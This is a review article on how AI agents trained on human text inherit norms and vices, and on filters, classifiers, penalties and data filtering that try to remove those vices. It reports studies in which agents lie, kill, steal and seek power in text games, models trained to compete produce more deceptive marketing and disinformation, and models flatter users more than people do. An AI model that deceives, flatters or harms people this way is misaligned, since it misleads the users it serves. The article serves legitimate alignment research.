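# Keeping human norms and removing human vices in AI agents that learn from human behaviour

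## How agents inherit norms and vices from human text

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from a very large collection of human writing. Many AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions as well as answer questions, now run on such a model, and some others learn from records of people playing a game. Both kinds of agent pick up human behaviour that no programmer wrote down as rules. They tend to return what belongs to someone else and keep agreements, but they also pick up abuse, deception and cutting corners, because people do those things and write about them. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the useful conduct and remove the rest.

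The *human-text prior* is the set of tendencies a model gets from learning to predict human writing, before any reward or instruction acts on it. A *prior-shaped agent* is one whose choices of action depend heavily on such a prior, or on a model of human play. A *commonsense norm* is an unwritten rule of conduct that most people follow and expect others to follow. A *vice* is a pattern of conduct common in human data that people, on reflection, would not want an agent to copy, even though they sometimes like it when they encounter it. *Selection* is any method that makes an agent imitate only part of human conduct. *Norm loss* refers to the useful norms, or the knowledge needed to follow them, that a selection method removes along with the vice.

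### From predicted words to actions

The writing that models learn from includes, in the list that *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) gives, conversations, debates, advice columns and online banter. A model cannot predict such text well without some expectation of how people behave. Take a story in which a passenger finds a purse on a bus seat. The next sentence might have her take it to the driver, look inside for a name, or slip it into her coat, and training pushes the model to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in human writing of that kind. (Writing is not life, of course. Authors dwell on thefts and pass over uneventful bus rides.)

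*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a base model, which has had only next-word training, produces plausible-looking text with no added standard of honesty or harmlessness. It may answer an insult with another insult, because that is often the plausible reply.

A developer can turn a language model into an agent by describing a situation in words, having the model continue the description, and using ordinary software to carry out the action it names. If the environment allows only certain actions, the software can instead choose among them by comparing the probabilities the model gives each one. In both cases, the agent does what the model predicts a person would do next.

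These expectations can be very accurate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They had 555 people in the United States rate appropriateness from 0 to 9, then asked language models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the averages than any participant did, and three later models each came closer than at least 96% of participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since they estimated the average while each person gave their own rating. It also doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from learning to predict human text, because all four models were trained further after that. The models' errors were correlated, and some were odd. For example,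 GPT-4.5 estimated an average of 2.7 for reading in church, but people's average rating was 6.4.

### Norms in a children's comic

An older and much smaller study comes closer to isolating what models learn from text, because its models had no training on human preferences. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that the American children's magazine *Highlights* has run since the 1940s. The strip shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not, so the researchers could label each sentence by the boy it described. They took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. This gave them 1,387 sentences, each labelled normative (Gallant) or non-normative (Goofus). They used half for training and half for testing.

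Their best classifier used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT classified 61.4% of the test sentences correctly without training on the comic and 90.8% with it. Two networks of other designs, which did not start from a pretrained language model, reached only 68.7% and 75.4% after the same training, so BERT's earlier training on general text probably explains much of its accuracy. Twenty people who tried the task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. BERT's higher score doesn't show that it understands good behaviour better than people do, because answers were scored against the comic and BERT had trained on nearly 700 of its sentences.

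Frazier and colleagues also ran a harder test, of transfer to other stories, using plot outlines from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and plot summaries of science fiction films and series from fan sites. Five crowd workers judged each sentence, and the researchers kept only the sentences on which the workers agreed or nearly agreed (555 from *Plotto* and 445 from the science fiction). The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for random guessing.

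| Test sentences | BERT, no comic | BERT trained on the comic | The same, with extra training on stories of the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 61.4% (0.27) | 90.8% (0.82) | – |
| *Plotto* | 52.9% (0.10) | 74.1% (0.34) | 83.8% (0.54) |
| Science fiction | 43.0% (−0.04) | 65.0% (0.38) | 87.4% (0.75) |

The 74.1% accuracy on *Plotto* is weak evidence by itself. The precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three quarters of those sentences carry the same label, so a program that always gave that label would do as well. One of the weaker networks scored 74.8% with a coefficient of only 0.10. The coefficient is the better guide, and it rises from around zero to between 0.3 and 0.4 on both sets of unfamiliar stories. Something general about conduct did carry over from the comic, but much less than the accuracy figures suggest. It is also not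 quite clear what carried over, because the researchers told the crowd workers to consider whether a behaviour would be surprising in its context, and surprising behaviour isn't necessarily wrong.

Tone alone clearly does not explain how the classifier tells Gallant's conduct from Goofus's. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) tested a standard program for telling positive from negative tone on the comic. It got 62% of the sentences right, against 94% for BERT, although the comparison was uneven because the tone program had not been trained on the comic. The classifier still has limits, because its norms are American, it reads each sentence without the ones before it, and, as Frazier and colleagues point out, anyone who swapped the labels would obtain a classifier that prefers the bad conduct.

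A classifier of this sort can steer an agent. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built small text games in which an agent learns from rewards, and used the comic's classifier to re-rank its options. The software multiplies the agent's score for each permitted action by the margin by which the classifier rates a description of that action "normative" over "non-normative". In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by a short route that includes beating an informant, or by a longer one that includes doing him a favour. An agent trained only on the game's reward learned the short route, while agents that used the classifier, either to re-rank actions or as part of the reward, favoured the longer one. In another game, a post-office clerk loses rewards by stopping to help people. The re-ranked agent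 often helped anyway, and collected about 40% of the best observed reward. The classifier was fragile, however. An agent that behaved well with two sets of wordings for the same actions behaved inconsistently with a third, and on average over the wordings, the classifier scored making fun of others as more normative than not.

### Why good and bad conduct arrive together

Next-word prediction does not distinguish examples to follow from warnings. A model must learn to predict theft in order to predict crime reports well, and it must likewise learn to predict abuse, even if only a small share of web text is toxic. Good and bad conduct can also appear in the same remark. In their 2025 work on the comic, Al Nahian and colleagues report that their classifier handled this line from a boy poorly: "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is a misdeed, but owning up to it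 is what a child should learn. Deleting the remark from the training data because of the misdeed would also remove the apology.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured how much unapproved conduct base models have learned. They compared 120 base models with "aligned" versions that the same developers had trained further, typically towards answers that human raters prefer. Both models in each pair predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in two repeated games of cooperation or coordination. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the aligned model predicted better in 57 of 71. Aligned models also did better in the first round of the bargaining games, but base models did better from the second round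 on, when the players had a history with each other.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a history gives people reasons to reciprocate and retaliate, and that further training makes this behaviour less probable because raters would not endorse it. They also argue that further training changes which patterns a model expresses without removing its knowledge of the others, since aligned models did worse only in some settings. This explanation seems right, with two qualifications. The decisions in the data are acceptances, refusals, purchases and choices to cooperate or defect, so the evidence bears more directly on retaliation than on bluffing, which Shapira and colleagues also mention. Retaliation is also not plainly a vice, since a buyer who stops dealing with a seller who lied helps keep sellers honest.

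Imitation alone does not separate norms from habits. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) defines norms as shared standards that a community enforces through sanctions. The researchers placed a newcomer agent in a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. When individual members also had quirks, the newcomer copied these along with the rule. The researchers then capped replies at 200 words and made the quirks long, such as writing a sonnet before the answer. The agents kept copying, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell steeply. Children, by contrast, copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The agents learned invented rules in conversation, so the result applies only by analogy to what models learn from human text, but it suggests that more imitation will not by itself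 remove the vices.

### Vices that people notice, vices that pay and vices that people like

Every selection method relies on some judgement of what is good, and vices fare differently under different judges.

People disapprove of some vices when they see them, such as slurs, threats and plain theft. A classifier can learn that disapproval and produce an *approval score*, a number that measures how acceptable a text or an action is. The prior already contains part of the knowledge needed. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports that BERT's internal representations reflect norms that agree well with human judgements of what one should and should not do, and that a score built on them reduced the toxic text a language model generated.

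Other vices can help an agent succeed. A lie can close a sale, for example, and an agent that learns from results will discover this whether or not anyone approves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated audiences and instructed them to stay truthful. Even so, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. *AI Deception* (2023) describes earlier experiments with text games in which agents trained for reward alone reached their goals most often and also behaved worst.

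Flattery is a more awkward vice because raters approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When forum readers had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, those who got flattering replies were less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality. Human text contains plenty of flattery, but the models exceeded the human rate, so learning from that text is unlikely to be the whole cause. A method that selects for approval will at best leave flattery unchanged, and may well increase it.

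### Selection as arithmetic

Many selection methods approximate one formula, an application of Bayes' rule:

p(action | good) ∝ p(action) × p(good | action)

Here p(action) is the probability the prior gives an action in the current situation, and p(good | action) is the probability that a judge would call that action good. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one multiplies the two numbers for each action, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) describes this factorization as widely used for steering generated text. *FUDGE* (2021) applied it one word-piece at a time, with a classifier that reads the unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will have the wanted quality. An exact answer would require summing over every possible continuation. *TRACE Back from the Future*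 (2025) explains that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so working systems have to estimate the answer.

An invented example illustrates the formula. Someone leaves a wallet behind, and a model of human conduct predicts that the finder will return it, keep it, or return it with a blunt warning that the owner's bag is hanging open.

| Action | Prior | Approval | Product | After conditioning | After a filter at 0.5 |
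|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return it | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | about 80% | 100% |
| Keep it | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | about 5% | 0% |
| Return it with a blunt warning | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | about 14% | 0% |

Conditioning on approval cuts theft from 30% to about 5% but also makes the warning somewhat less common. *Filtering*, which deletes training text or bars actions that score below a threshold, removes both entirely. The owner gets the wallet back but walks off with the bag still open. This is the simplest form of norm loss. The judge is as responsible for it as the threshold, having scored the warning low for its manner without considering its usefulness. A score of 0.8 would have preserved the warning under both methods.

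Training on human preferences works similarly. Shapira and colleagues quote the standard result for its best outcome, π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where π₀ is the base model, r is the reward, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to π₀. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval figure and β is 1, this is the same as the selection formula. A smaller β makes the selection stronger. At β = 1/3 the approval figures are cubed, and in the wallet example theft falls below 0.1% and the warning falls to about 3%. Strong selection therefore approaches the filter's result without using a threshold.

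### Where selection can act

Developers can intervene at several points. The earliest is the training data, which they can filter or supplement with better examples. They can also use *conditional training*, which keeps all the text but labels it by score, so that they can later ask the model only for text with the good label.

Selection can also be part of imitation. In *return-conditioned imitation*, an agent learns which actions went with each *return*, the total reward collected in an episode, and then takes the actions that go with a high return. The formula still applies if "good" means "successful", so the vices to watch for here are those that increase the return.

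At a still later stage, when the agent chooses an action, software can bar or re-rank its options, as in the superhero game. Software can also keep the agent close to an *imitation policy*, a model that predicts what a human would do in a given situation. The developer can then measure how far the agent has moved from that policy using *KL divergence*, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

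A model that learns to predict many writers learns many characters, some honest and some dishonest. A prompt or further training can favour one of these characters, or *personas*, each with its own manner and values. Changing the prompt takes less effort because it leaves the model unchanged.

Three questions apply wherever the selection happens: how much of the vice the method removed, which useful norms or abilities it also removed, and what nobody measured. The last is easy to neglect. In the wallet example, a researcher who counted only thefts would record a perfect result for the filter and report nothing about the open bag.

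## A moral filter on game-playing agents

Researchers used text adventure games as an early way to test selection on agents that act. The player reads a scene description and types a command such as "open door", and the program displays what happens next. Because the source code contains every event that can occur, someone can read through it and label each theft or kindness the player could commit before any agent plays.

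In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morality of acts in 25 Infocom games from the 1980s. They called the collection Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and lying, trespassing and rudeness are each a 1. Among good acts, saving a life is a 3 and helping someone altruistically is a 2. A "bad" label means only that the act has something bad about it, which other considerations might outweigh. Two annotators separately labelled 42 scenarios and agreed on every broad category and on 95% of the 1-to-3 ratings.

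The games' own scores turned out to be a poor guide to conduct. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives nothing for helping an old man. Experts had written walkthroughs that reach the full score quickly, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in them were immoral. (Betrayal can pay in a similar way in the board game Diplomacy.)

### How the filter works

The agent in these experiments, CALM, was introduced in 2020. It is directly prior-shaped because its commands come from GPT-2, a small language model further trained on walkthroughs that people wrote for hundreds of text games. In each scene, GPT-2 proposes commands that a human player might type. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained it without the 25 games they were testing.

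A second network then learns a *Q-value*, Q(c, a), for each proposed command. This is an estimate of the total future reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in context c and plays well afterwards. Each command's probability is e^Q divided by the sum of e^Q over all the proposed commands, so commands with higher Q-values are more likely.

The filter changes the Q-values before that step:

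Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is an immorality score from RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained further on moral judgements about short everyday scenarios. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty size, γ, to 10.

| Command | Q | Probability | Above the threshold? | Q′ | Probability with the filter |
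|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take purse | 3 | 67% | yes | −7 | under 0.01% |
| Wake innkeeper | 2 | 24% | no | 2 | 73% |
| Go north | 1 | 9% | no | 1 | 27% |

Subtracting 10 from a Q-value divides the command's weight by about 22,000. In the selection formula, this is like multiplying each weight by an approval of either 1 or almost 0, so in practice the penalty works as a filter. However, if the classifier flags every proposed command, all the Q-values fall by 10 and the probabilities don't change. The filter cannot add a decent action that GPT-2 failed to propose.

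The classifier also reads only a sentence made from the command, such as "I take purse.", without the description of the scene, so it has no information about whether the purse belongs to anyone. To find out how much this matters, Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same filter with perfect judgments, taken from the games' own labels, in place of the classifier's.

### How much immorality it removed

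Each agent started from five positions in each game, ranging from the opening to 80% of the way through the expert walkthrough, and played episodes of at most 100 commands. The immorality figure is the sum of the degrees of all acts in an episode that harm others. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent won.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion | Immorality per 1% completed |
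|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's proposals | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM without the filter | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the filter | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with a perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The filter cut immorality by 39%, based on the article's averages, although its text gives 64%. CALM's average is about 65% higher than the filtered agent's, so the researchers may have divided by the smaller number. They seem to have done the same when they described a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34% rather than 26%. The text also gives the number of games with lower immorality as 23 of 25, but the game-by-game figures show 22.

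About half of the improvement came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, in which CALM behaved unusually badly. Average immorality fell by roughly a quarter in the other 23. The perfect judge removed 96% of the immorality with the same formula, so the weakness lay mostly in the classifier. Given one immoral and one other command drawn at random from GPT-2's proposals, the classifier scored the immoral one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

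The random agent picked blindly from GPT-2's proposals and still reached 2.75, so learning from reward added only a little to the vice already in the proposals. NAIL, an older agent that uses hand-written rules and no language model, scored 2.59 over 300 steps, three times the length of CALM's episodes. The agents differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that much of CALM's bad conduct came from its model of human play.

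Hendrycks and colleagues also tried weaker forms of selection. Subtracting the classifier's raw score, without a threshold, left immorality at 2.42 and reduced completion to 3.08%, because small errors in the score affected every choice. Another version deducted 0.5 points of reward for each immoral act. With perfect labels, this penalty left immorality at 1.26, about ten times the figure for the filter with the same labels. An agent has to commit an act before it can learn from the penalty, and the act's reward may still outweigh the penalty. However, the penalty can depend on an action's consequences, which the filter cannot take into account.

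The filter barely lowered completion, and the researchers conclude that it does not sacrifice performance. The evidence for that is thin, since these agents won on average less than 4% of the points that remained. Even in *Zork III*, its best game, the filtered agent won only about 11%. At CALM's skill level, most harmful acts earned no points, so avoiding them had little effect on its score. The expert walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, yet more than one in six of their rewarded actions is immoral. An agent that could reach those points would probably lose some of them under a strict filter.

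### Whether good actions survived

The Jiminy Cricket labels cover good acts as well as bad ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues could have used them to test for norm loss. In an appendix, they plot good acts for CALM, the filtered agent and the experts. They report that the filter reduced harm to the agent itself and that the experts did more good for others. But they give no numbers for the two agents' good acts and don't compare them, so it is unclear whether the filter preserved helpful conduct or suppressed some of it.

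The filter may have removed some kind acts along with immoral ones. The researchers chose the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of the proposed commands that were not immoral. With a penalty of 10, the agent practically never takes a flagged command, so the filter removed about one acceptable option in ten along the walkthroughs. Many of these were presumably trivial, like examining a wall. The filter also cannot favour a kind act over a neutral one, because it can only penalise commands.

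Earlier in 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues had directly measured helpful conduct in their much smaller text games, which used the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier. Their re-ranking could raise an action's score as well as lower it. In a game set in a sports team's dressing room, about 40% of the re-ranked agent's counted actions were optional, considerate ones, such as helping teammates. An agent trained only for the game's reward learned to skip these actions.

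The way an agent used the classifier's score made a large difference. In the post-office game, where the player loses points for helping a customer, two agents that used the score to adjust their reward learned to help almost nobody. Judging by their formulas, this is probably because both multiplied the game's reward by the score, so a helpful act that earned zero still earned zero. Re-ranking applies the score directly to the choice of action, so the agent could still choose helpful acts.

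### Stronger players of the same games

Language models have since become much better at these adventures. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same 25 games, with harm scores based on the same labels. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 37.8% progress without hints, with a harm score of 17.2. With Infocom's official hint booklets, it averaged 70.0% progress and finished five games, and its harm score was 21.8.

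These percentages are not comparable with CALM's 3.68%, because Phan and colleagues count essential checkpoints instead of points, allow 500 commands, and let the model return to any earlier moment and try again. Dividing the harm score by the number of commands gives a rough comparison. Without hints, GPT-5 accumulated about 3.4 per hundred commands, while CALM accumulated about 3.5 in episodes of up to 100 commands from the games' openings. GPT-5 is a far more capable player but was apparently no less harmful, although it had no moral instruction either, and its prompt said the goal was to finish the game.

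Models that make similar progress can do different amounts of harm. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made nearly identical progress without hints, but their harm scores were 18.7 and 30.4. Continuing to play after getting stuck adds harm for little progress. When Phan and colleagues extended GPT-5's games without hints from 500 to 800 commands, progress rose from 37.8% to 41.2% while harm rose from 17.2 to 26.2. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same pattern in CALM, which won most of its points early in an episode but kept doing harm at a steady rate.

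Phan and colleagues did not test a filter, so their results can't show how much one would hold back a player who gets far enough to need the immoral moves.

### Mixing a judge into a trained agent

A later study, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used agents that do make progress on their task. It worked with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of options instead of typing commands. Labels on the options record ethical violations such as killing, stealing and deception, as well as power-seeking and reductions in other characters' well-being. The researchers chose ten games that cover a broad range of these violations.

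They first trained one agent per game purely for points. These agents are less prior-shaped than CALM, since human authors wrote the options but no model of human play proposes or ranks them. Separately, the researchers trained a classifier for each kind of violation on other games in the benchmark. When the agent plays, software mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

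P_agent comes from the agent's Q-values. P_classifier gives higher probability to options that appear to avoid the chosen violation. The weight α runs from 0, where only P_agent determines the choice, to 1, where only P_classifier does. The steering is called "test-time" because a user can change α or choose another violation at any time without retraining the agent.

Mixing is gentler than the multiplication in the selection formula. Suppose the agent gives a 90% probability to fighting a guard and 10% to talking, while the classifier gives them 2% and 98%. Multiplying and rescaling would reduce the probability of fighting to about 16%, while mixing with α = 0.5 would reduce it only to 46%. This mixing is equivalent to tossing a coin in every scene to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses. An option the agent strongly prefers therefore stays fairly likely, but the classifier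 chooses about half of the moves without regard to the agent's plan.

The table shows points as a percentage of those available and total violations relative to random play.

| Player | Points | Total violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Agent trained for reward | 29.67 | 162 |
| The same with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| The same with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Agent with a conscience added in training | 27.65 | 106 |
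| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B with a moral prompt | 12.39 | 97 |
| Perfect labels for one violation | 13.1 | 82 |

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points, but the agent lost nearly half its score, which left it not far above random play. At α = 1, it scored no better than random play. The conscience row is for an agent trained with a penalty much like the Jiminy Cricket filter. That agent kept 93% of the points and still avoided 56 of the 62 excess violations, probably because it could learn a plan that avoids the penalized options, whereas mixing interrupts a plan that depends on them. For someone who wants the task done, the older method looks clearly better on these totals.

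A result in the study's appendix weakens the case for mixing more than the researchers acknowledge. They reversed the classifiers to steer the reward-trained agent towards violations. With α at 0.4 or 0.6, the total still fell from 162 to about 109 or 110. About 52 points of the 62-point drop therefore occurred whether the classifiers steered the agent towards violations or away from them. Most of the drop must come from disrupting the agent's play, which lowers both its game score and its violations towards the random level.

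The direction of steering does matter for the particular violation the classifier targets. With α = 0.8, agents steered away from deception scored 71 on it, and agents steered towards it scored 159. For killing, the scores were 74 and 144. So the method can increase or reduce a chosen vice, but it is much less effective at reducing bad conduct in general. False alarms also limit its precision. Going by Mujtaba and colleagues' accuracy figures, only about one in nine of the options flagged as killing really involved it. They argue that false alarms pose little risk because they make the agent more cautious, but a false alarm can also steer the agent away from something useful.

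The results come from ten games that differ greatly. For the reward-trained agent, the average killing score was 162, with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. Two of the study's tables also give different scores for physical harm at α = 0.5 (85 and 104).

### One vice in place of another

When a filter makes one action less likely, the other actions together become more likely. Suppose an agent facing a guard would kill him 50% of the time, lie to him 30% of the time and turn back 20% of the time. If the filter removes killing and rescales the other probabilities, the agent lies 60% of the time and turns back 40% of the time. It now lies twice as often, although the odds of lying relative to turning back haven't changed.

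Mujtaba and colleagues found signs of this in their games. They steered agents against one violation at a time and computed how the violations were correlated. Killing, physical harm and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, so reducing one often reduced the others. Deception and spying tended to move the opposite way. The researchers suggest the games' structure is responsible, because a scene with a violent option often also has a milder wrong, such as a lie.

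Most people would consider it an improvement if an agent lied instead of killing. But an agent steered hard against deception might do the reverse and choose to fight rather than lie. Someone who tracked only the deception score would count that as success. The total would not show the change either, because the study defines it as the number of scenes with a violation of any kind. Jiminy Cricket's degrees handle this better because they weight a killing three times as heavily as a lie, though three is surely too low a multiple.

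Correlations between agents' overall scores do not show how often an agent swapped one act for another in the same scene, and the researchers did not count such swaps. The agents with perfect labels offer some indirect evidence of them. Each avoided a single type of violation, and those targeted violations fell to between 16 and 44, while total violations fell only to 82. Part of that gap arises because any one type makes up only part of the total, but a designer still can't rely on removing one vice to reduce the others. When the researchers targeted two types at once, they weighted them equally and left open how to set priorities between them.

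### Telling a model to be good

The remaining agents in the study used no filter. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, read each scene and chose an option from the list. The ordinary prompt told it to complete achievements and maximize its points. The moral prompt told it to exemplify "a good and moral person", to be kind and helpful, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy or power-hungry.

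With the moral prompt, total violations fell from 104 to 97 and points from 12.84 to 12.39. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that the moral statement steered the model effectively with little loss of points. But the moral prompt also replaced the instruction to pursue points with a question about which option best fitted the good behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moral statement. The small drop in points also means little, because the model barely outscored random play even without the moral prompt.

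The effect varied across vices. Stealing fell from 91 to 80 and non-physical harm from 101 to 89. Deception stayed at about 108 despite the explicit rule against lying, and spying rose from 105 to 112. When the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the moral prompt reduced the total from 100 to 98, but killing rose from 80 to 92. Without error ranges, it is hard to tell which of these changes are more than noise. Results from a small model that plays near the random level are also weak evidence of what moral prompts can do, and researchers have since tested such prompts on other models.

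### What the labels leave out

MACHIAVELLI's labels cover wrongdoing in detail but cover much less of the norms that an agent keeps. A player who tells no lies gets the same deception score as one who also volunteers a difficult truth. The benchmark does label broken promises, which bear directly on the norm of keeping agreements, but Mujtaba and colleagues used only the ten most frequent violations, and broken promises were not among them. They also group influence on other characters' well-being under power-seeking and treat a lower figure as better, so making someone happier could count against an agent.

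Jiminy Cricket has labels for rescue and altruistic help, but its main results use only the labels for harm to others. Two agents that do equal harm therefore get the same immorality score, even if one also saves a life.

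## Removing toxic text before training

The filters on game-playing agents act when the agent chooses a command, leaving its model of human play unchanged. A developer can intervene earlier by deleting abusive text before a language model trains on it. With less abuse to predict, the model should produce less of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several developers of leading models have mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Most of the public evidence comes from much smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

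### How a threshold deletes a document

Most of this research uses the definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Under this definition, toxic language is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service's classifier was trained on online comments that people had labelled. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for the estimated probability that it is toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore means more certainty than a score of 0.6, but not necessarily worse abuse.

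A filter deletes every document that scores above the chosen toxicity threshold, so it can delete a whole court report, including the verdict, because the report quotes a threat.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by training models with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's makers had already dropped pages containing words from a list of slurs, insults and vulgar terms, and only about 0.6% of the remaining pages score 0.5 or more. Welbl and colleagues set much stricter thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Even the mildest, 0.2, deleted 15% of the pages, so the classifier had rated at least 96% of the deleted pages as more likely harmless than toxic.

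To measure abuse, the researchers gave each model the openings of web texts and had it write 25 continuations of each. They counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5. To measure what else the models had lost, they used the standard gauge of how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

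A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 10%.

| Threshold | Pages kept | Toxic at least once, harmless openings | Toxic at least once, toxic openings | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
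|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The filter reduces abuse, and human raters confirmed the direction of the change, but the returns diminish quickly. Among toxic openings, deleting the first 15% of pages cut the share that drew a toxic response by 24 percentage points, and deleting another 63% of the collection cut it by only 22 more. The model trained with the strictest filter still wrote something toxic for two in five of those openings.

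The strictest filter also made the model generally worse. The model's loss was close to that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Much of this is probably because it had far fewer distinct pages to learn from.

Some of the remaining measured toxicity comes from classifier errors. Welbl and colleagues had people read the continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75, and the readers judged most of those from the heavily treated models harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

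### Text about minorities and text by them

A classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity will also delete harmless pages that contain it. Welbl and colleagues tested the effect of filtering on Wikipedia sentences about actors. Without the added filter, the model predicted sentences about women (loss 3.414) almost exactly as well as sentences about men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase after it. The filter therefore created a new weakness on text the model had predicted well.

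Filtering had a similar effect across dialects, where it widened a gap that was worse to begin with. African American English makes up about 0.07% of C4's documents. The model trained on unfiltered data had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in that dialect, compared with 4.77 on tweets in what researchers call White-Aligned English, so its perplexity was already about twice as high on the African American English tweets.

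*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with methods applied after a model is trained. It tested four methods on GPT-2. The one closest to filtering trains the model further on non-toxic comments only. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, use a classifier or a second language model to steer each new word away from toxicity. The last generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

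The researchers compared tweets in White-Aligned English with equivalents in African American English, after removing the toxic ones. They also collected harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose on all the tweets, which the researchers attribute partly to the change from comments to tweets, but it rose disproportionately on the minority text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned an identity. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi, which has an adjustable strength, that ratio approached 400 at the strongest setting tested.

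That last figure exaggerates the practical damage, because the model still produces text at GeDi's usual setting even though its perplexity is close to infinity. Better evidence comes from crowd workers, who compared the treated models' continuations of 100 tweets with plain GPT-2's. Quality was consistently lower when the tweet was in African American English. The workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often for these tweets as for those in the other dialect.

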